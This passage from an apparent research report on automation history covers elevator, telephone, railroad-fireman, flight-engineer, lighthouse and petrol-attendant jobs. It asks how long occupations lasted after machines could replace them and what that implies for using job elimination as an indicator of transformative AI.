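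It is also doubtful that automatic elevators would have kept New York open in 1945. The union's own history, 32BJ SEIU's *Our History*, reports that the strike affected about 1.5 million people, as Henn does, but adds that they would not cross the picket lines. Parziale's (2021) master's thesis on the strike also emphasises respect for picket lines, along with sympathy strikes by other workers. Maintenance workers belonged to the same union local as the operators, so buildings with push-button elevators could have had pickets too. According to Parziale, employers responded politically, securing the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to restrict sympathy strikes and similar tactics. The strike also ended with a ten-year peace agreement, which gave owners less reason to fear another walkout just as operatorless elevators came on the market.

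Construction probably had more influence on the pace. The New Orleans building of 1950 began an office construction boom after two decades in which the city had built very little. If other cities also built little during the Depression and the war, there were few new towers in which to install the systems of the 1920s. Old towers already had working elevators, which were expensive to replace. In the mid-1950s, according to Elevator World's *The Escalator at Mid-Century*, most elevators still needed operators, and only new buildings had operatorless ones.

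In 1963 the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for 74 elevators. Management planned to have 58 automatic elevators running by the end of 1965 at a cost of $2 million, or about $34,000 each. It expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of roughly $6,200 a year per dismissed operator. The investment looked good, but it came thirteen years after Dallas and would still have left the building with 35 operators.

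The strike may have given New York's building owners another reason to convert to automatic elevators, which would fit the steep fall in the union's figures. But it does not explain why the change began around 1950, when automatic doors and new buildings became available at the same time.

### Fear, reassurance and rules

Public fear, which Henn gives as the main reason for the half-century delay, explains only part of it. For the first 25 years the technology was unsuitable for large buildings, and people in small apartment houses did ride without operators. Fear mattered more after 1950, when for a while it kept operators working in elevators that could run entirely without them. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker report that most elevators in big new buildings were automatic by design, but that owners would employ operators until they believed tenants were "brave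 enough to do their own button pushing".

Manufacturers tried to shorten this period by adding recorded voices to elevators. Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in 1954, in a New York building with ten automatic elevators. It played tape recordings that asked passengers to press a button or let go of the door, and explained what had happened if the car stopped. Otis followed in 1955 with "Elevoice", which could also announce floors and the goods on sale. Advertisements showed children and grandmothers riding alone. The car also had a red stop button and a telephone for emergencies.

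Some of the features that reassured passengers became legal requirements. The New York City Administrative Code's *Section 27-994* requires an emergency signal or telephone in any elevator that ever runs without a designated operator. The New York State Senate's *Mirrors in connection with self-service elevators*, a state law on apartment buildings, requires a mirror that lets people see whether anyone is inside before they enter. Both rules require equipment that does part of what the operator did, which makes it easier for an owner to manage without an operator, and neither protects the operator's job.

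The mirror rule reflects a fear of other passengers more than of the machine. In 1963 some young women in New York refused to board an empty car and waited until about half a dozen people were in it. No police figures showed that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular, but some newer buildings put television cameras in the cars and had the doorman watch the screens. The job of watching who came in had moved there to another occupation. Sixty-three years later, The Chief's *Tenants and union shut the door on replacing workers* reports that tenants and the union at a Manhattan apartment building are resisting the owner's plan to replace its doormen with a "virtual doorman".

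### The operators who remain

Shortman predicted in 1963 that within a decade the elevator man would be "a thing of the past" in New York. In 2017 more than fifty buildings in the city still had operators, mostly apartment buildings with manual elevators. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, Lee Bowser runs a 1926 Otis elevator three days a week in the Young Quinlan building in Minneapolis. At the Churchill Downs racecourse in Kentucky, elevator attendants give directions and check visitors' wristbands.

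The New York subway has the most contested of these jobs, at five deep stations in upper Manhattan. The transit authority automated the elevators there in the 1970s but kept the operators. It cut them to one per station in the early 2000s. It planned to remove the rest in 2007 and again in 2018, but withdrew both plans after opposition. In June 2023 it tried again. Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations* (2023) reports that the authority wanted to move about two dozen people to cleaning jobs because new elevators had better security and communications systems. A judge then paused the removal of 19 operators, according to The Chief's *Judge pauses MTA plan to remove elevator operators*.

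In TWU Local 100's *Union Fights MTA Staffing & Safety Cuts at 5 Northern Manhattan Stations*, a union officer defended these operators by arguing that the stations can feel desolate and that riders worried about crime want to see more uniformed workers. That may be a good reason to have someone there, but it has nothing to do with driving the elevator. The job is closer to a guard's, and it has kept its old title because the person sits in an elevator.

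The first task listed under *Elevator Operators* in O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database, is pushing buttons or moving levers to control the car. So a subway attendant who presses a button for passengers counts as an operator, as does someone who drives a manual car from 1926. The list also includes loading freight and moving it with a handtruck, which an automatic elevator does not do.

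Elevator operators probably meet a 99 percent threshold for elimination, since few known jobs remain, but they do not meet a definition that requires nobody to do the job. The remaining jobs do not show that machines cannot do the work. Manual elevators survive because their owners have not replaced them, and attendants in automatic cars mostly do something other than operate the elevator.

### What the case implies for the indicator

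The machines that replaced elevator operators needed almost no intelligence. They consisted of motors, relays, switches and springs, and they worked decades before anyone built a general-purpose AI. If someone in 1950 had treated the end of an occupation as a sign of transformative AI, the end of this one would have been a false alarm. The job was unusually easy to automate because it was narrow. The car could only go up or down a closed shaft and stop at a fixed set of doors, and passengers could press the buttons themselves. The case is therefore weak evidence of how capable a machine must be to replace someone with a broader job, such as a nurse or a lawyer.

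The employment figures also gave no early warning. The number of operators rose throughout the 59 years between Coyle's design and the Dallas building, and 37,000 people still held the job twenty years after Dallas. New buildings were a much better guide. By 1954 most elevators in large new buildings were designed to be automatic, although the national number of operators was still close to its peak. For other occupations, the equivalent might be whether newly founded firms hire anyone for the job.

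People who knew elevators well were poor at predicting when operators would disappear. In 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor with decades of experience, applied for a patent on a system of cameras that would let operators run the cars from a console in the lobby. He thought fully operatorless elevators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic, but the Dallas building opened the same year. Operators in Philadelphia told a reporter in 1952 that their jobs were safe for many years. Shortman made the opposite mistake in 1963, when he expected the last operators to disappear sooner than they did.

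AI could spread faster than automatic elevators did, because a firm can adopt software without rebuilding a shaft or waiting for a construction boom. But old equipment caused only part of the delay in eliminating operators. The subway stations have had automatic elevators since the 1970s, and their operators stayed because passengers wanted a person there.

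## Telephone operators and the ninety-year changeover

Connecting a local telephone call was about as narrow a task as driving an elevator. An operator asked the caller for a number and plugged a cord into the matching socket on a switchboard. An inventor had built a machine to do this by 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, still had people doing it in 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) used census data and AT&T's archives to work out why this one task took so long to automate.

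### From Kansas City to Catalina Island

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the automatic telephone switch. According to industry lore, the local operator was the wife of a rival undertaker and steered Strowger's customers to her husband. In the system that grew out of his invention, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange, the building where the lines of up to 10,000 subscribers met. The pulses moved a series of selectors, which connected the caller's line to the line being called.

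Small independent companies used the new switches first. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) dates the first commercial system to 1892, in La Porte, Indiana. AT&T's regional companies, which together formed the Bell System, followed much later.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents mechanical switching |
| 1892 | An independent company opens the first automatic exchange |
| 1902 | AT&T begins experimenting with automatic equipment |
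| 1917 | AT&T's engineers recommend it for large cities |
| 1919 | The Bell System installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32 percent of Bell telephones are on dial |
| 1940 | 60 percent are on dial |
| 1978 | The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, switches to dial |

Some of the delay occurred because early automatic equipment was not good enough. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. The equipment did not match operators on speed and errors until about 1917, when the company's engineers expected it to reduce the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent. The changeover took about 60 years instead of 90 if it is measured from when machines could do the work as well as people and more cheaply, which was around 1917 for large cities.

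### One task with many connections

Telephone companies had designed almost their whole business around operators. The operator who answered a call also timed it and wrote the billing ticket. She helped callers who did not know a number and sent for the police or a doctor in an emergency. According to Price, the Bell companies thought of this as a personal service. An operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages for them, and might try to find someone around town who had not answered. A dial did none of this, so an exchange needed another way to handle billing, information and emergency calls before it could do without the operator who took each call.

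The equipment had to change too. Every subscriber needed a telephone with a dial, and often a new number and a new directory. Some exchanges needed a new building. Since AT&T could not convert the whole country at once, it also had to develop switchboards that could pass calls between manual and dial exchanges.

Telephone numbers were a less obvious obstacle. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, such as "Walnut 4270". This worked with an operator, but callers couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only ten digits. The solution was to print letters next to the digits, so that a caller could dial W-A-L, which the switch received as 9-2-5, and then 4270. People could keep using the exchange names they knew. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might not have been possible without this invention, although it had nothing to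 do with how the switch worked.

Telephone companies taught customers to dial through newspapers, radio, films shown before the main feature, and in-person demonstrations. Some people resented having to place their own calls. Bell managers had long objected to automatic switching for the same reason, because it passed a little of the operator's work to the customer.

Finally, dial service changed AT&T's costs. Spending on operators' wages rose with the number of calls, while switches required a large upfront investment. AT&T needed regulators' permission to adjust its prices to match. It also had to defend the job losses, which newspapers reported in city after city and which eventually led to hearings in Congress.

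AT&T gradually developed a routine for converting exchanges. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years. Workers then cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes, a step called the "cutover".

A simple model in the same study shows why a firm might reject a machine that does its own task more cheaply. Suppose each activity in the business, such as billing, combines its own task with switching. Automating either task saves α/2 per unit, and using the same kind of technology for both saves a further β. The cost of an activity is then:

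- 1 − β if people do both tasks
- 1 − α/2 if a machine does only the switching
- 1 − α − β if machines do both

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, replacing only the operators raises the cost per unit from 0.85 to 0.90, because the mismatch costs more than the machine saves. Replacing everything lowers it to 0.65, but the firm has to pay for automating every task at once, which is worthwhile only if the market is large enough or the machines are good enough.

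The operator's job combined switching with timing calls and writing tickets. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that this combination was not the main obstacle, since AT&T separated the tasks without much trouble and gave them to other workers. The census supports their view that the whole business had to adjust. After a cutover, a city's telephone industry had nearly 50 percent fewer operators but more clerks and mechanics. It also had fewer electricians and more electrical engineers. The archives show which changes AT&T had to make but not how many years each one took, so they are less useful for measuring the delay.

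### Why large cities came first

These obstacles help explain why AT&T started late, but not why it needed another 59 years after Norfolk, when it already knew how to convert an exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of that time to the economics of small towns.

A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 450 subscribers has about 101,000, while a city with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion. The city has 100 times as many subscribers but about 10,000 times as many possible connections. Operators in a large city had to learn more exchange names and reach more sockets, and a call often had to pass through several operators. If the cost of manual service grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible connections, so does the saving from a machine that makes each connection cheaper.

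The order in which cities converted fits this explanation. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. Over 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas, so many small exchanges remained. Catalina Island had only about 2,000 residents when it converted. The Depression slowed the work, and wartime limits on copper stopped it for several years, but neither lasted long enough to explain the delay.

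The independents, however, had started in small towns, where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock for a few calls a night. This doesn't necessarily contradict the explanation. Early switches could save a small exchange the cost of a night operator long before they could handle a large city's traffic, and better machines later saved the most in large cities. But no one could have predicted from market size alone where automation would begin.

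Accounts also differ on how much wages mattered. Price thinks rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main reason the Bell System changed its mind. Company records mention higher wages and a shortage of suitable operators. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, did not convert earlier than others. Wages may therefore help explain why AT&T began when it did, but apparently not which cities it converted first.

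### More dials and more operators

The number of operators in the country grew for the first three decades of the changeover. Price puts it at around 178,000 in 1920 and about 342,000 by mid-century, when well over half of Bell telephones had dials. Americans were making many more calls, and operators still handled long-distance calls and the exchanges AT&T had not yet converted. National employment was therefore a misleading measure of how far automation had gone, and the share of telephones with dials, which AT&T recorded, was a roughly accurate one.

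Forecasts of when operators would disappear were inaccurate. At the congressional hearings around 1940, one prediction was that telephone service would be completely mechanised "in a few years", but it took 38 years. The economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested in 1964 that the occupation's decline might be nearly over, because "in the foreseeable future no machines will be devised" that could handle the variety of calls operators still took. The number of operators had fallen below 250,000 by 1960, and the Bell System installed its first permanent electronic switching system in 1965.

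### What happened to the women

Nearly all operators were women, and in the early decades most were under 26. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied how the cutovers affected these women and the girls who would otherwise have become operators. No complete list of cutovers existed, so they searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports and added a 1937 list from AT&T's archives. They matched the cutover dates to census records from 1910 to 1940.

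The main analysis covers about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 converted to dial service before the 1940 census. Cities of this size usually converted all at once, so they can be compared before and after. Cities that had not converted show what would probably have happened without the change. The timing was also partly luck, because each regional company made its own decisions. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, waited until 1939.

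After a cutover, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. These jobs had made up around 2 percent of employment for young women. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many more women had entered work through the job than held it at any one time. Its loss may have closed that route to 10 to 15 percent of the generation most affected.

Yet young women in these cities were about as likely to have a job as before. Among those in work, the share who were operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share who were typists or secretaries rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties more often went into office work, which paid about as well as operator jobs, while teenagers more often went into restaurant work, which paid less. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries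 that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire.

The finding that employment held up is uncertain. The estimated change in the share of young women with jobs is 0.03 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.8 to +0.9. The number of operator jobs lost was equal to 0.66 percent of all young women in these cities, so the data cannot quite rule out that none of the women affected found other work, though the growth in restaurant and office jobs makes that unlikely. Young women's employment did fall after cutovers in the cities that the Depression hit hardest, so the recovery seems to have depended on a healthy local economy.

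Women who were already operators did worse. Most women changed their surname when they married, which makes it hard to follow them from one census to the next. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,500 operators over ten years by using family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants had already linked the records. They compared these women with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a cutover.

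Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to be working as telephone-company operators, a drop of about a third from the usual rate. Those who had been over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women still in work, those whose city had converted were about 11 points more likely to have changed occupation or industry, and they worked in occupations that paid around 5 percent less. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to switchboards elsewhere.

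According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, unions accused AT&T of deliberately creating mass "technological unemployment", while the company replied that it had mostly not replaced people who left or retired. Turnover was high enough for AT&T to shrink its workforce quickly without many dismissals. But the women who had made a career of the job were the least likely to leave by choice, and they lost the most.

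### The work that remained

Dial equipment at first replaced operators only on local calls. Operators still connected long-distance calls, looked up numbers, took emergency calls and helped callers who had misdialled. This work was harder and went to more experienced women. Young women born in the United States made up 72 percent of the telephone industry's operators in 1910 but only 28 percent in 1940. The job kept its name, but it shifted from girls leaving school to older women, many of them married.

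Operators also worked outside the telephone industry, at private switchboards in hotels, hospitals and large firms. The census counted 2,400 of them in 1910 and 41,170 in 1940. Official statistics now treat switchboard operators as a separate occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* defines them as people who relay calls on a business's telephone system. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* defines telephone operators as people who look up information in directories, help with billing requests and may handle emergency calls, a definition that does not mention connecting ordinary local calls.

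Both occupations have shrunk quickly this century. The table below begins with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and ends with a projection from the bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, updated in August 2026.

| Year | Telephone operators | Switchboard operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 46,420 | 226,890 |
| 2011 | 14,890 | 132,680 |
| 2025 | 3,500 | 35,400 |
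| 2035 (projected) | 2,500 | 26,200 |

More people worked on private switchboards in 2002 than the 182,000 who worked as operators in the telephone industry in 1930. So for a time the residual role was larger than the original job had been at the start of the changeover.

Few of the remaining telephone operators work for telephone companies. In 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 4,600 operators, including 1,080 in general hospitals, 790 in doctors' offices and 530 in hotels, but only 550 in telecommunications. The total had barely changed from 4,630 in 2020. Arizona State University's career guide *Telephone Operators* still lists watching the signal lights on a switchboard and pressing buttons to make connections among the job's tasks.

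### Was the occupation eliminated?

Measured by employment, the occupation has nearly been eliminated. The number of telephone operators fell 99 percent, from 342,000 in the middle of the twentieth century to 3,500 in 2025. If the decline between 2002 and 2011 was steady, the loss reached 90 percent around 2004, about 26 years after the last manual exchange closed and 115 years after Strowger's invention.

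The answer changes if switchboard operators count as part of the same occupation. The two groups together had 38,900 workers in 2025, about a fifth as many as the 1940 census found across all industries. The loss since the peak is larger than the loss since 1940, but nobody seems to know how large the peak was. The blog Conversable Economist estimates that "maybe another million" women worked at private switchboards around 1950. That estimate is hard to reconcile with 41,170 in 1940, unless it includes people who ran a switchboard as part of another job. Even if the estimate is right, the combined loss is about 97 percent, still short of a 99 percent threshold.

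The data are also poor for an occupation this small. Data USA's *Telephone operators* gives a workforce of 30,258 in 2022, more than six times the bureau's counts for 2020 and 2023. The bureau surveys employers, while the higher figure probably comes from people reporting their own jobs. A forecast that the occupation would lose 95 percent of its workers could therefore be right in one dataset and wrong in the other.

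Bessen's count of occupations lost to automation leaves out telephone operators because their category still existed in 2010. The historical census data use one code for operators at telephone companies and at private switchboards. In 2011 the two corresponding modern occupations still had about 147,600 workers, roughly three quarters of the 1940 total. The count therefore does not show that machines had taken over the main task decades earlier and ended most operator jobs for young women in one city after another.

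It is also unclear whether automation was the main cause of the most recent losses. AT&T's local switching was fully automatic by 1978, so the jobs lost since then mostly involved other work, such as finding numbers and helping with unusual calls. Machines took over some of that work. But people also began to look up numbers themselves, which is closer to self-service, and payphones and third-party billing became rare, which is technological obsolescence.

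### How far one monopoly can stand for other industries

AT&T was an unusual company, which in some ways makes its slowness more informative. It had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, so the common reasons for adopting a machine late do not apply. Regulation does not obviously explain the delay either. Regulators capped AT&T's profit as a percentage of its capital, which gave it a reason to buy expensive equipment, and it often used a cutover to justify higher prices.

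Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AT&T would have moved faster if it had faced competition. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt it, because rivals would have divided the market and left each company with fewer calls over which to spread the cost. They cite a study in which cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install efficient kilns. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. These cases show that the delay was not peculiar to AT&T or its regulators. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the cases don't show how a competitive industry would have behaved.

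The early independents are a better test of whether a lack of competition delayed automation. By 1907 they had about half of the American market and competed hard with Bell. In 1910, by Price's figures, only around 300,000 of more than 11 million subscribers had automatic service. If the independents still had half the market, and all the automatic lines, only about one in twenty of their customers could dial a call. Most of these companies were new and had no old system to protect, but they still chose operators. Lack of competition was therefore probably not the main reason for the first two decades of delay.

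The long wait in small towns is harder to generalise to other industries because it depended on costs that grew with the square of the number of customers. Such costs are typical of a telephone network but not of a law firm or a warehouse. In most industries, a machine that pays for itself in a large firm should reach smaller firms sooner than dial service reached places like Catalina Island.

The difficulty of changing one task that affects many others is much more common. When the US tax authority began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it also had to create a new taxpayer identification system, move work from branch offices to central ones and reorganise its staff. Feigenbaum and Gross expect uses of AI to vary similarly in how much other work has to change. A program that detects fraudulent payments can fit into a bank's existing work, whereas one that changes how doctors make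 diagnoses may require a hospital to change much of the work before and after. If they are right, how soon AI replaces people in a task will depend heavily on how much else has to change with it, which a test of the AI on that task alone will not measure.

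## Jobs that law and union contracts kept after the machine came

Regulators did little to slow AT&T's change to dial telephones, but in other industries written rules kept people at work after machines could replace them. American railroads employed firemen on diesel locomotives, which have no fire to tend. United Air Lines flew the Boeing 737 with three people in the cockpit until 1981, although the federal regulator had approved it for two in 1967. Congress ordered the Coast Guard to keep one lighthouse staffed, and in 1949 New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own gas. Where such a rule exists, an occupation's survival is poor evidence that machines cannot do the work.

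### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A steam locomotive needed a fireman to tend its boiler fire. Some railroads ran electric locomotives without firemen as early as 1910, and diesels without them in rail yards in the 1920s, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), written by a panel that President Reagan appointed to investigate a railroad labor dispute. In October 1936 the firemen's union demanded a fireman on every type of locomotive. Most of the country's railroads agreed the following February, with exceptions for some commuter trains and light yard engines.

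At the time, the large railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, and six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels. The promise therefore cost them very little at first. It became expensive as they replaced steam locomotives with diesels, which they finished doing around 1959.

The railroads first made a concerted attempt to end the rule in 1956 but failed. A presidential commission then studied railroad work rules for more than 13 months and concluded in February 1962 that thousands of firemen were not essential to safety or efficiency. When the two sides still could not agree, Congress passed a law in August 1963 that sent the dispute to a board for binding arbitration. Presidential Emergency Board No. 177's *PEB 177 Report* later noted that Congress had never before ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike.

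The arbitrators found that few if any freight and yard jobs needed a fireman for safety. Their award of November 1963 let the union keep firemen on 10 percent of those jobs in each district. Firemen with two years' service or less had to leave with severance pay, while those with more than ten years could stay. The dispute involved roughly 30,000 jobs, and by the railroads' count, about 18,000 firemen left on these terms within two years.

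One condition of the award did concern missing equipment. According to the D.C. Circuit in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969), a yard engine needed a fireman until it had a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the driver lets go. On engines without this device, a second person still had a safety function unrelated to tending a fire.

The award expired after two years, and the courts then stopped the railroads from using it to cut more jobs. A 1972 agreement let the railroads run any freight or yard train without a fireman. But each railroad still had to employ enough firemen to work on passenger trains, move locomotives around depots and train as engineers, so the job had become partly an apprenticeship.

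In 1985 Reagan's panel recommended ending the remaining firemen's jobs by not replacing the people who left. The Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past* put the number of jobs at about 5,000. The panel thought the firemen's duties had disappeared by 1960, and called the 22 years since the award "a tribute to their bargaining efforts". By then the firemen's representatives defended the jobs mainly by arguing that the 1972 agreement had settled the matter for good.

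### Flight engineers

The point at which machines could replace the flight engineer is harder to date. Flight engineers monitored the engines and fuel and, on early overseas routes, repaired the aircraft at remote airfields. The DC-6 entered service in 1947 with a cockpit for two. After a series of accidents, the Civil Aeronautics Board ruled in 1948 that every airliner certified for a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer. Pilots and flight engineers had asked for a third crew member because of heavier traffic, more complex aircraft and fatigue. The airlines' representatives replied that the engineer's old duties no longer existed on domestic routes.

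In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a rule based on the crew's workload. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the 737 in 1967. These dates come from a chronology by McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*.

After that, union contracts decided how many people flew a 737. Arbitrators set United's crew at three in 1970 but let Aloha Airlines fly with two in 1971 because its routes had good weather and little traffic. Another airline, Wien, had to use three from 1973, and its pilots struck in 1977 when it tried to change to two. By 1979 only United and Western still had a third person in the cockpit. Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner* dates United's change to a crew of two to 1981.

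*Aviation's Safeguard*, published by the pilots' union ALPA, says the third seat began instead with Boeing, which required a crew of three on the first 737s, partly because of the union's own policy. That is hard to reconcile with the FAA's approval of the aircraft for a crew of two.

Flight engineers sometimes lost their jobs even when airlines kept the third cockpit seat. In 1961 a federal board settled a dispute at one airline over who should sit there, choosing pilots over flight engineers.

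In March 1981 Reagan asked former FAA head McLucas and two other experts whether new airliners were safe with two pilots. They held ten days of hearings, observed dozens of flights from the cockpit and tried a Boeing 767 simulator. Supporters of a third crew member argued that pilots needed another pair of eyes to avoid collisions, help at busy moments and cover if one of them fell ill. Opponents replied that automation had reduced the workload, and that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others.

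The task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third crew member. McLucas and colleagues noted that American airlines had flown more than four million passenger flights in 1980 without a fatal accident, and that 42 percent of departures had a crew of two. Having no fatal accidents in roughly 1.7 million two-pilot flights is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per million. That record could show that flying with two pilots was not very dangerous, but one year of data was too little to show that a third crew member made no difference. Personal experience did not settle the question either, since pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

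Eastern Air Lines had agreed to keep a third crew member on the Boeing 757, but the aircraft entered service with two pilots. Automated systems took over part of the flight engineer's job, and the pilots did the rest. Flight engineers kept working on older aircraft that had an engineer's panel until airlines retired those planes. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) now opposes removing the second pilot, also on safety grounds.

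### Lighthouse keepers and Boston Light

No rule of this kind caused the delay in replacing most lighthouse keepers. *Lighthouses transferred to the Federal Government* gives dates for the main inventions. A device that replaced burned-out lamps came into use in 1916, an automatic radio beacon in 1928 and an alarm for unattended electric lights by 1933. In 1934 the lighthouse service equipped a lightship, an anchored vessel that served as a lighthouse, to run entirely by radio control.

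But remote stations had to wait for power lines, and the Coast Guard began its main automation programme only in the 1960s. The National Park Service's *History of Lighthouses in the United States* dates the start to the mid-1960s, while the Lighthouse Preservation Society's *America's Lighthouse Legacy* gives 1968. By 1990 the Coast Guard had automated every US lighthouse except Boston Light.

The Coast Guard was preparing to automate Boston Light too when Congress intervened in 1989. The act, which the U.S. Lighthouse Society reproduces, required the government to operate the light "on a permanently manned basis". Congress gave heritage and public access as its reasons, since Boston was the oldest lighthouse station in the country, and did not suggest that ships would be less safe without a keeper.

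The Coast Guard automated the light anyway in 1998 but kept the keeper. According to the National Park Service's *Boston Light*, the keeper no longer had to climb the stairs twice a day. The remaining job was to look after the station, its history and its visitors. Stuck and McNamara's *Dr. Sally Snowman Retires as the US Coast Guard's Last Lighthouse Keeper* reports that Snowman, keeper since 2003, retired in December 2023. The station has had no keeper since, so the requirement to staff it permanently was met for 34 years. In August 2026 the GSA, which manages federal property, offered the lighthouse free to any suitable organisation that would preserve it.

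Keepers had also maintained and protected their stations, which a lamp changer could not do. With no one living on site, many stations fell into disrepair and were vandalised, which the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation (2018) describes as an unintended result of the automation programme. Travelling maintenance teams now look after about 400 lights. A test of whether a machine could keep the lamp burning would not have measured the value of having someone on site.

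### Petrol stations, where customers took over the work

Self-service at petrol stations is a useful contrast because it hardly counts as automation. The pump does much the same in either case, and the driver holds the nozzle instead of an attendant. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer‐employee substitution*, used US census data on petrol stations from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, all else being equal. They add that the usual measures of productivity exaggerated the improvement because customers did the attendants' work without pay.

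In 1949 a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, was selling petrol for about four cents a gallon less than its neighbours. The state banned self-service that May. The Hackensack owners sued, saying they would have to add at least four workers a day. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against them in *Reingold v. Harper* (Heher, 1951).

Other station operators were the main sponsors of the ban. Heher observed that they had long favoured laws to control prices, though they argued for this one as a fire-safety measure. The court would have struck down a law that merely kept prices up, but it left the legislature to judge the danger. A dissenting judge pointed out that the only expert witness at the legislature's hearing, a fire-protection engineer, knew of no serious fires at California's self-service stations. The engineer had opposed banning stations with attendants to supervise, such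 as the one in Hackensack.

In January 1990, the New Jersey Legislature replaced the ban with a new one, *An Act establishing safety standards for retail gasoline stations*. Besides fire, the legislature cited petrol fumes, crime, and the difficulty of self-service for disabled and older drivers. It also found no conclusive evidence that self-service lowered prices in the long run. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that bans raise costs and therefore prices.

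Oregon banned self-service gas in 1951, partly for fear that drivers would slip on wet ground, according to Convenience Store News' *Oregon Lifts Ban on Self-Service Gas* (2023). The state relaxed the rule for small counties in 2016 and ended the general ban on 4 August 2023, but it kept some of the work for attendants. Rose's *Oregon drivers are now allowed to pump their own fuel* reports that in the 16 most populous counties, at least half the pumps must have full service, and an employee must be available to work them. Land Line's *Oregon authorizes self-serve gas throughout state* adds that stations cannot charge more for full service.

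### How much of the delay came from the rules

| Job | Machine or method ready | Job ended or shrank | Lag | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firemen, freight and yard trains | 1920s in yards; diesels had replaced steam by 1959 | Large cut 1963–65; phase-out of the rest recommended 1985 | 26 years from 1959 | National union agreements |
| Third crew member, United's 737s | 1967 | 1981 | 14 years | Union contract and arbitration |
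| Lighthouse keepers outside Boston | 1934 | 1990 | 56 years | None |
| Keeper of Boston Light | 1989 | 2023 | 34 years | Act of Congress |
| Petrol attendants, Oregon | By 1949 | 2023, in part | 72 years from the 1951 ban | State law |
| Petrol attendants, New Jersey | By 1949 | Ban still in force in 2023 | At least 74 years | State law |

Several starting dates are debatable. If the DC-6 shows that two pilots were enough in 1947, the wait for a two-person crew lasted 34 years. The lighthouse figure starts from a single radio-controlled lightship, which was far from a cheap and reliable system for every lighthouse site.

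Lighthouse keepers outside Boston kept their jobs longer after the machine came than the firemen did, though no rule protected them. A long delay therefore does not prove that a rule was responsible. Comparing cases with the same technology but different rules gives better evidence, and in the three cases here the rule clearly mattered. Canadian railways agreed with the firemen's union to run trains without firemen while American railroads were still fighting over it. Aloha flew the 737 with two pilots while United used three. In 2023, drivers could fill their own tanks in every state but New Jersey.

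### Why some unions resist and others bargain

In *Adapt or Resist?*, Parker (2022) argues that a union's response to automation depends on how many occupations it represents. Parker assumes that union leaders want to stay in office and so do what the typical member wants. In a union with one occupation, nearly everyone faces the same threat and wants to fight. In a union with several, most members keep their jobs and may gain if the firm becomes more profitable. If the leader of such a union fights automation and loses, the members who wanted to fight lose their jobs, and those who didn't want to fight remain.

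Parker compares two American cases from 1950 to 1975. Industrial unions, which represent many occupations, cautiously accepted automation, while New York's newspaper typographers, whose union represented a single trade, kept it out for more than a decade. Two cases are too few to show how general the pattern is, and unions that accept new machines may do so because they have less power to stop them.

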